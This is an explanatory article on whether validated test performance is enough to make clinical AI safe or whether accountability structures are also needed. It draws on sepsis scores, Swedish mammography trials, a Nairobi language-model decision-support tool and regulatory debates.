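# Whether performance validation can make clinical AI safe without accountability structures

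## What validation, accountability and safety mean in clinical AI

Clinical AI is machine-learning software, including language models, whose output influences or makes decisions about a patient's care. Hospitals use it to read scans, identify patients who are about to deteriorate and suggest diagnoses, and members of the public use some products directly. The people who build, buy and regulate this software disagree about what makes it safe. Some hold that a system is safe once tests show that it performs well enough, while others hold that safety also depends on people and organisations who must monitor the system, explain and correct its failures, and bear consequences for them. A middle position, staged authorisation, is to start a system in narrow, supervised use and widen its permitted uses as evidence from practice accumulates. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "validated",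 which people apply to anything from a test on old records to a randomised trial with a hundred thousand patients.

### Three systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a score that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the software uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication from the patient's record. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. The original version applied one fixed formula at every hospital. In November 2022, Epic released version 2, a large set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients.

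Outside the United States, breast screening programmes usually have two specialists read every mammogram. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), a team that included Google researchers, tested a Google system that would replace one of the two readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish trial, used a different product. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them.

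A language model has more open-ended uses. A doctor can describe a puzzling case and ask for likely diagnoses, or a patient can type in symptoms at home with no clinician involved. The model answers in free text, so there is often no threshold to set and no simple count of right and wrong alerts. Researchers commonly grade its answers to written case descriptions instead.

### What the test figures mean

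Take 1,000 imaginary hospital patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, and a risk score that sorts them like this:

| | Has sepsis | Does not have sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who answers an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis. That probability is the positive predictive value, and despite the high sensitivity and specificity, it is only 40 of 135 alerts, or about 30%. This value falls as the condition gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, which is closer to the rate in breast screening, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false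 ones, a positive predictive value of 7.5%.

All three figures apply to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare the condition is, so a score with a good AUC can still produce many useless alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2 of Epic's score, along with low positive predictive value and a high alert burden.

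AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a sepsis score is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have sepsis. Halving every risk that score reports would not change its AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but each risk would then be half what it should be.

A sensitivity figure depends on what counts as having the condition. When Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the same software had a sensitivity of 91%. Both figures are correct, but they would give a buyer very different ideas of the product.

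### From stored records to patients

Developers first run the software on stored records of past cases whose outcomes they already know. This is cheap and fast, and it puts no patient at risk. The next step is external validation, which tests the software on patients from places or periods not used to build it. This matters because performance often drops on these patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 from outside studies.

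After that, a hospital can run the system silently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) defines this as testing a model prospectively in its intended setting without affecting anyone's care. Silent testing reveals faults that stored records cannot show, such as inputs that arrive late or more alerts than a ward could handle.

In the NHS study, for example, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. After about two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old records, so it still ranked cases as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new cases. The team adjusted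 the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the human readers'. They also found that the screening service's computer system could not import the software's results automatically and required a reason for every recall, which the software does not give. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes, however, that there is no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare and that methods vary widely.

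Clinicians first see the output at the next stage, in early prospective studies of how people use the system. These studies measure how often users override it, whether it slows them down, and whether they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should prompt doubt. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places this stage between silent running and a randomised trial.

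An outcome trial compares what happens to patients treated with and without the system. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial is far stronger evidence than a test on stored images, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have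 caused trouble.

The last step is monitoring the system in use for drift, which is a change in performance as patients, equipment, practice or the software change. Drift is harder to detect when the condition is rare. The London sites had 73 screen-detected cancers among the 9,266 cases, and the figures varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warned that it is difficult to tell drift from ordinary variation.

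Few products go through the whole sequence. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of AI devices approved by the US regulator had evidence from prospective clinical trials.

### Safety

Device makers can take their definition of safety from *Medical devices* (2019), the International Organization for Standardization's risk-management standard, known as ISO 14971. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm includes injury or damage to people's health.

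The figures in the table above count errors, which are not risks in this sense. Of the 10 patients with sepsis whom the score missed, some will be fine because a nurse notices the fever anyway, and some may die. Of the 95 false alerts, most will waste a few minutes, a few may lead to antibiotics that the patient did not need, and together they may make staff more likely to ignore later alerts. To work out the risk, someone has to find out how often each kind of error leads to harm and how bad that harm is.

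Deciding which risks are "unacceptable" also takes judgement. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but the standard specifies no acceptable level. According to its introduction, patients, doctors, companies and governments can value the same risk differently. The judgement is often implicit in a statistical threshold. Gommers and colleagues used a 20% margin, a choice that evidence alone could not settle. AI-supported screening would pass if the data could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. The best estimate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval extended to 18% higher, so the trial passed narrowly. With a 10% margin, the same data would have failed.

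The standard also covers a device's whole life, from conception to disposal, and requires manufacturers to collect and review information after sale and act on it. A company that follows ISO 14971 therefore cannot treat safety as proven at launch. However, the standard applies to manufacturers and does not cover decisions about using a device in a particular procedure. A hospital also makes safety decisions when it switches on a sepsis score, picks its threshold and decides who gets the alerts.

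### Accountability

People often use "accountable" simply as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue. He separates it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which one party can call another to account, which is the meaning relevant here. His earlier article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), sets out the mechanism's parts. An actor, which can be a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal, such as public embarrassment,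 and can include a veto.

Much of what passes for accountability in clinical AI doesn't meet this definition. A company that publishes its accuracy figures is being transparent, and a forum may need those figures, but publishing them doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about them. Official advice can also fall short. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, have recommended that hospitals test and monitor their AI tools. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen noted that the Commission had not said it would make the recommendations part of accreditation. Doing so would turn the advice into accountability almost immediately, because in almost every state a hospital needs that accreditation to bill the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid.

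An accountability structure is a standing arrangement that assigns such duties. Some structures apply before a product is used, such as a regulator that can refuse to authorise it or a hospital committee that can refuse to install it. Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, wants hospitals to write down before deployment who receives each output, who must acknowledge it, how staff record disagreement, and when to pause or retire the model. He warns that without these rules, everyone assumes that someone else has checked.

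During use, a person who can reject the system's outputs reviews them, which is called human oversight, and there may be a named safety officer who can switch the system off. Oversight alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. A doctor who can overrule the software is a safeguard, but she is accountable only if she may later have to explain why she did or did not overrule it. Counting errors every month continues validation during use, and this monitoring becomes part of an accountability structure when a particular person has a duty to read the counts, act on them and answer for any failure to do so. Incident reports, investigations, product recalls, professional discipline and liability (the legal duty to compensate for harm) come after harm or a near miss.

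Regulators work mainly at the first of these points, with some powers later on. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, usually by checking whether it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices, and the maker then applies the CE mark. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees a similar system of approved bodies, and Great Britain accepts many CE-marked products. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara, the mammogram software in MASAI, has both FDA approval and a CE mark. Much hospital software has neither. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that no federal regulator, and probably no state regulator, ever reviews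 the vast majority of medical AI. Each hospital is then left to check the software itself, which Cohen estimates costs $300,000 to $500,000 for a complex new algorithm. Chatbots that patients use at home have no hospital to check them.

### Two claims under one name

The claim that validation is enough can mean two things, because "performance" can mean accuracy on a dataset (the narrow sense) or the measured effect on patients when clinicians use the system in practice (the broad sense). *AI as an intervention* argues for the broad sense and advises developers to start from the patient outcomes that a system should improve and work backwards.

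Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4, working alone, scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning about written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 is now an old model and written cases are not patients, so the trial is weak evidence of how well today's systems reason. But it does show that software can score highly without much improving the scores of the doctors who use it. Anyone who claims that narrow performance is enough has to explain why the gap between the software's score and that of the doctors using it would not matter, or argue that the software should work without the doctor.

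The claim about broad performance is much harder to dispute. A well-run outcome trial already includes the effects of alerts that nurses ignored and bad advice that doctors followed, because it measures what happened to patients. A critic has to point to something the trial could not cover, such as a different hospital, next year's software update, or a harm too rare to appear even among 100,000 people.

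Broad performance always depends on the people who use the software and the rules they work under. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, inside a national programme with its own rules and checks. The rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women was the result of the software, the radiologists and the programme together, so a clinic that used the software without radiologists could not rely on the trial.

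## The case that validated performance is enough

The strongest case for relying on validated performance is that a clinical AI system is safe for a particular use once outcome trials show that patients do at least as well with it as without it, as long as somebody repeats the measurements when the software, the patients or the clinic change. People who put performance first usually ask for more than a good score on stored records, which hardly any serious writer on clinical AI thinks is enough to make a product safe. On this view, a hospital with evidence from outcome trials doesn't need to know how the software reaches its answers, and deciding who will take the blame for a mistake doesn't make patients any safer.

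Defenders of parts of this position mean different things by performance. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, wants trials against standard care that measure outcomes patients would care about, which is broad performance. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) is mainly about whether an algorithm's outputs are correct, which is narrow performance, and claims only that a reliable algorithm deserves belief. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) proposes a narrow test for language models, but as a minimum alongside an evaluation of the finished product.

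### Treatments that nobody can explain

London points out that doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have often led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers had to stop a trial of beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer early, because more of the people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better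 guide than a good explanation, and that insisting on interpretable software will harm patients if it is less accurate.

Critics often respond with the case of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. The pattern was real, because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The critics want models that people can read, so that a doctor can spot the odd weight on asthma and correct it. London thinks the fault lay in the proposed use. The network predicted deaths under usual care, and nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care. A trial of that use would also have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after some asthmatic patients had been harmed, so reading the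 model still has some value as an early check.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker for software that changes. Lithium is the same chemical in every hospital, but each hospital trains the current version of Epic's sepsis score on its own patients. To allow for this, London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks developers have validated it for, and hospitals to audit it after deployment. Somebody has to enforce those restrictions, so his version of the argument already includes some accountability.

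Durán and Jongsma offer a more general account of why a doctor may believe software that she can't inspect. They call it computational reliabilism. A belief is justified, on this account, if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor may trust its next answer because the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. She can judge its reliability from four kinds of evidence:

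- tests against known solutions and real data
- checks that results don't depend on some quirk of the model
- a record of similar designs that worked or failed
- the judgement of experts

They also doubt that explanations would help as much as people hope. Developers often add a second program to explain the first, for example by colouring the parts of a scan that influenced the result. But the doctor has to trust that the second program describes the first correctly, and she usually can't check that either.

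Durán and Jongsma say that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on a result. If a reliable algorithm reports a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics at once to be safe. Another might wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The prediction doesn't show which of them is right. In their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that doctors have a duty to prevent harm as well as to answer for it afterwards, and must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data behind it were good. They therefore agree with the performance view only that opacity is no reason to distrust a well-tested system.

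### The cost of waiting

The patient's alternative to clinical AI is the care available now, so test results that look unimpressive next to an ideal doctor may still be an improvement. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, complains that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. If he is right, hospitals will tend to wait too long to adopt clinical AI.

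Delaying a system that outperforms clinicians harms patients. Suppose that clinicians miss 10% of cases of some disease and a system would miss 7%. If 100,000 people with the disease visit clinics in a year, the clinicians miss 10,000 and the system would miss 7,000, so a year's delay means 3,000 more missed cases. Nobody files an incident report about software that a hospital didn't install, so these patients rarely appear in arguments about caution.

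The calculation is right if the 7% figure holds for the clinics where the system will be used. Suppose the system might miss 15% of cases there, and that two months of silent running would reveal this, while without the test nobody would notice for a year. If the system is as good as its makers hope, the two-month delay leads to 500 missed cases. If it misses 15%, the test prevents 5,000 extra missed cases. With these numbers, the test is worth doing if the chance of the 15% miss rate is above one in eleven. Delay is therefore a good reason to oppose slow procedures that yield no useful information, but a poor reason to skip a quick local check. The calculation also includes only missed cases, which a system can reduce simply by raising more false alarms.

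Members of the public seem less worried about delay. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops that the polling company ran in March and April 2026 for the Health Foundation, a British charity. The 78 participants ranked accuracy as the top priority for regulation. They generally expected a tool to do at least as well as the relevant clinician would in a real-world setting with enough time. That standard is slightly harder to meet than matching present care. But they also regarded human oversight as an important safeguard, especially for diagnosis, and saw speed as a benefit to pursue only once accuracy and oversight were in place. They wanted monitoring after deployment, clear accountability and regulators who could step in.

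*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshops with the Health Foundation's annual polling and reaches a similar conclusion. People largely support AI in health care, provided it has strong safeguards, and they consider both accuracy and human oversight essential. Although the views of seventy-eight people can't show which system harms fewer patients, they do bear on which risks are acceptable. Proponents of the performance view must answer that question before they can set a pass mark.

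### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the best evidence for the performance view. When its final results came out in early 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and Lund University reports that they found 29% more cancers at screening.

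The 12% drop in interval cancers, though, could easily have been due to chance. If the rate without AI stays as it was in the trial, the best estimate is about 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, with a confidence interval from about 62 fewer to 32 more. So a country that delays using AI can't be sure that it is missing more cancers as a result, though it can be much surer that it is using up the time of radiologists, who are in short supply.

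The 29% also needs careful interpretation, because not every extra cancer found is necessarily a benefit. There were 82 interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities that Gommers and colleagues report, those counts imply that the radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without. So they found nearly 80 more cancers early, but only 11 fewer surfaced between rounds. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later round, so finding them earlier gained those women time. Others may be overdiagnosis, and the trial can't yet separate the two groups. The interval cancers look slightly less dangerous with AI (75 invasive ones against 89, and 38 larger ones against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive and don't claim to have ruled out chance.

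Even with those gaps, the trial was large, randomised and run in ordinary practice, and the system did no worse than usual care on an important measure while saving a great deal of work. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method. A supporter of the performance view can reasonably argue that those regions had enough evidence to do so.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi

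Evidence for language models is thinner. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers 11 studies of AI advice in primary care, and only five reported patient outcomes. The most informative work comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship and work without a doctor beside them.

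Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning the officer can choose to open, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. The version researchers studied in 2025 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians judged care from written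 notes, so some of the tool's advantage may have come from prompting officers to write more down. All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the other. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the AI group had an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which was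 not a statistically significant difference.

Reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans of the officers with AI, but there was no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The higher-rated notes and plans had not led to a measurable benefit for patients, at least within two weeks, which is why proponents of the stronger version of the performance view ask for outcome trials.

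The safety results were reassuring but limited. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but later warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, so the lack of a difference doesn't prove equal safety. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

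This limit applies to rare benefits too. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she says she would have sent home on any other day. A few such cases could justify a tool that cost about four US cents per patient, but they would barely show in a trial of this size. Wealthier countries also can't assume the same benefit. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers caution that the findings still need testing where care is already of a high standard.

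Results can also depend on who does the assessing. When Penda introduced its first version of AI Consult in 2024, its own quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September of that year. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk present in the officer's first draft. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between none in 100 and 7.8%, so the two teams probably judged harm by different standards. Anyone who relies on performance validation to establish safety therefore has to specify who will carry it out.

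### Tasks for the software alone

Some supporters of the performance view think software should do certain jobs without a clinician, because people add errors and delay. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, for example, the model working alone scored higher than the doctors who could consult it.

The Nairobi trial also provides some support. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts thought the officers' decisions were justified in just 28.4%. Much of the good advice was therefore not fully followed. But 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an autonomous system would have acted on those too. The experts reviewed only red alerts, so their figures can't be used to estimate what the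 software missed.

MASAI is a better model for this idea because the software alone decided which mammograms a second radiologist would not see. The task was narrow, one radiologist still read every scan as a fallback, and the trial measured what happened to the women as a result. That evidence is good grounds for letting the software do that job, but not for removing the remaining radiologist.

### A minimum standard for the model

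Trials are slow, and language models change quickly. GPT-4o was well behind the best models by the time the Nairobi results came out in June 2026, and Penda had designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. Supporters of performance testing need a way to judge each replacement without enrolling another 10,000 patients.

Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, suggests that regulators treat language models as ingredients. Australia's medicines regulator already keeps a list of permitted ingredients for some medicines, and manufacturers can choose freely from it. Under this proposal, a company could use any language model that meets a minimum accuracy and stays below a maximum rate of confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with no indication of uncertainty.

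His benchmark has 142 questions about Australian rules on subsidised medicines, billing, professional duties, urgent referral, and vaccination and screening. He put them to 28 models between July and October 2026. Accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%, and confident errors from 6.6% to 47.8%. The two measures can point in different directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered only 54.7% of the questions correctly, but it declined to answer about a fifth of them, so it made fewer confident errors than ten more accurate models. A clinic that sends unanswered questions to a person could find that useful. (Epstein tested this model through a different service from most of the others, which may have affected how often it declined.)

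Epstein acknowledges weaknesses in his test. Most wrong answers became right when he supplied the relevant rule, and one model's score rose by 36 percentage points. The product built around a model can therefore matter as much as the model, and using a permitted model doesn't guarantee that the product is safe. Epstein also wrote the answer key himself, and no independent clinician has reviewed it. His answer on how long a teenager should take antibiotics after rheumatic fever came from guidance that had been out of date since 2020, so he had marked 19 models wrong for giving the current advice.

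The pass mark is also questionable. He raised it from 90% to 95% after seeing results, and he discloses that his project would have continued if he had found that models fail. The best model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%), with a confidence interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. That range includes both pass marks, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the model passes at either level. He also didn't test any clinicians, so nobody knows whether 92.7% is better or worse than what patients get now.

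The idea is sensible as a screening test for models. Epstein says it would also need independent review of the answers, a threshold set in advance, and a body that keeps the questions secret and retests models as the rules change. A regulator would then have to bar models that fail from use in products, because otherwise the standard would only rank models.

### Clinics that already had checks

The trials in Sweden and Nairobi took place in organisations that were already good at catching mistakes. Sweden had radiologists and the rules of a national programme. In Nairobi, Penda had a quality team and electronic records that let managers monitor care as it happened, and it had introduced automatic reminders in 2019 and 2020. Korom and colleagues report that within 12 months of introducing the reminders, alongside other improvement work, adherence to clinical guidelines rose from the national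 baseline of 40% to more than 90%. A critic can say that these trials show that AI is safe inside an accountability structure but provide little evidence about AI without one.

Supporters can reasonably reply that both groups in a randomised trial work under the same managers, audits and rules, so any difference between the groups comes from the AI system. If Penda's audits made care safer, they did so for patients in both groups.

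This is correct, but the critic asked a broader question. A trial measures the system's benefit in one setting, and that benefit may depend on the checks around the system there. A tool might prevent 10 injuries per 1,000 patients but also give dangerous advice that would cause 15 if nobody stopped it. In a clinic where staff stop 12 of those 15, the tool prevents a net seven injuries. In a clinic where staff stop none, it causes a net five. A perfectly run trial in the first clinic would correctly find a benefit there, but that finding would be wrong for the second clinic.

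Some of the checks in Nairobi also came with the tool. Penda's staff spent months adjusting it, relaxing a threshold that set off too many red alerts and fixing a fault that showed officers one pop-up after another. In the 2025 study, the benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the tool, and Korom and colleagues list this encouragement among the conditions for success. This work was meant to make the AI group's tool work, so it wasn't the same for both groups. The randomised trial comes closer to testing the software by itself, since Penda added no incentives or enforcement to increase its use, and the trial's result for patients was inconclusive.

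A determined supporter can accept all this and ask for more trials. Researchers could test whether audits or named safety officers protect patients from bad software, as they would test any other intervention, by randomly assigning clinics to use the same system with or without them and counting the injuries. Neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan researchers ran that comparison. It would be hard to do, because the severe harms these checks are meant to prevent are too rare to detect even with 10,000 patients, and an ethics committee might well refuse to let a clinic operate without the checks.

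## The case that accountability structures are needed

People who want accountability structures as well as good test results usually give two reasons together. The safety claim is that these structures prevent injuries. The fairness claim is that somebody owes an injured patient an explanation and redress, such as compensation, however rare the injury is. The two are easy to confuse because a single hospital inquiry can serve both, but they need different support because injury data could refute only the safety claim.

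A system can also satisfy either claim without the other. A fund that paid every injured patient without investigating what went wrong would provide redress, but the software would keep making the same mistakes. A confidential reporting scheme might get those mistakes fixed quickly without anyone telling the injured patients that software was involved.

### A system that never errs

A sepsis score that never missed a case or raised a false alarm in any hospital, now or in the future, would not need accountability structures to be safe, because a safety officer would have nothing to correct and staff would have no incidents to report. But nobody could know that a system was this good without continuing to check it, which is a reason to check real systems.

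If the software made no mistakes, nobody would need redress for them, but part of the fairness claim would still hold. A patient with sepsis might still react badly to the antibiotic and ask why the doctor gave it. As the example of the premature baby showed, a correct prediction doesn't settle whether to treat at once or wait, so somebody made that choice and can give reasons for it.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that if a doctor follows a software recommendation without fully controlling or understanding it, the patient can reasonably want to know why. Clinicians implicitly promise their patients good judgement and competence, and patients tend to believe that their doctor means them well, whereas software has no goodwill towards anyone.

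This supports explanations better than it supports compensation, and people can reasonably want something without having a right to it. A defender needs a further argument, perhaps that anyone who takes a risk on another person's behalf owes that person the reasons. Fairness might also affect which risks are acceptable, and so what counts as safe under ISO 14971. A patient could accept a one-in-10,000 risk of injury from a hospital that would explain the injury and pay for her care, but refuse the same risk from one that wouldn't. Because her chance of injury is the same at both hospitals, the example doesn't help show that accountability prevents harm.

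### From a measurement to a response

The simplest argument for the safety claim is that a measurement protects patients only if someone has the duty and the power to act on it. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis a month, and a change in how the laboratory reports results cuts the sensitivity of its AI sepsis score from 80% to 60%. The score then misses 20 patients a month instead of 10. If the new figure goes into a report that nobody has to read, and the fault lasts six months, the score misses 60 extra patients. If a named doctor has to read the same report and can get the fault fixed within a month, it misses 10 extra patients.

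Someone must also be responsible for following up on each alert. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* reports interviews about software that flags patients at risk of suicide. One clinician asked who would be liable if a flag appeared while they were off sick for a few days and nobody responded. The patient would then get no help even if the software were perfectly accurate. Another clinician thought that sharing the flags with a care team would reduce the liability, or at least give everyone a duty to follow up. That might work, or each team member might assume that a colleague had phoned the patient.

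Companies also often choose the tests for their own products, and profit from good results. Outside reviewers found worse results for Epic's and Penda's tools than the companies had, though neither gap proves bad faith. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that researchers often choose test data because it is available, even if the patients differ from those the software will serve.

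Hospitals can try to protect themselves. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, recommends steps that include asking vendors for data on bias, testing on local data and auditing regularly for bias. But vendors can refuse, and many hospitals can't afford to test everything themselves. Independent testers would solve much of this problem, though somebody would still have to make companies submit to testing and stop clinics from using products that fail.

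People also learn little from failures unless somebody reports and investigates them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the failures of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a wrong sequence of commands, the machine could deliver radiation while indicating that it had delivered none, and the technician would then give the dose again. There were six known accidents involving massive overdoses, and the operators' only sign of a problem was that patients complained of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, following months of inquiries that traced them to a software fault that a technician with one complaining patient could hardly have identified.

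Learning from AI failures may be harder. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, note that clinicians often improve their practice after an incident. They fear that if nobody understands how the software went wrong, staff will only learn not to trust it. But an investigation doesn't always need to explain the software's inner workings. It could find that the errors began after an update or affected patients on one ward. *Clearing the Fog*, a review of the ethics of AI medical devices, found studies calling for clear models for investigating such incidents.

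When several organisations share the work, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for a failure. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the "problem of many hands". The developer can say that the hospital chose the threshold, the hospital that the developer vouched for the product, and the doctor that she followed hospital policy, and all three may be telling the truth. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, which deals with software that monitors hospital infections, calls the division of liability between these parties legally ambiguous. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist predicted that "it's still going to be the doctor".

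### Why naming the doctor is not enough

Software can't answer to a court or a regulator, so some person or organisation must answer for what it does. It doesn't follow that the doctor should answer for all of it, though many people think the doctor should be the one accountable. *AI governance in health care* (2026), an opinion article on KevinMD, says that "responsibility never transfers to software". According to Lawton and colleagues, official guidance in the English health service requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

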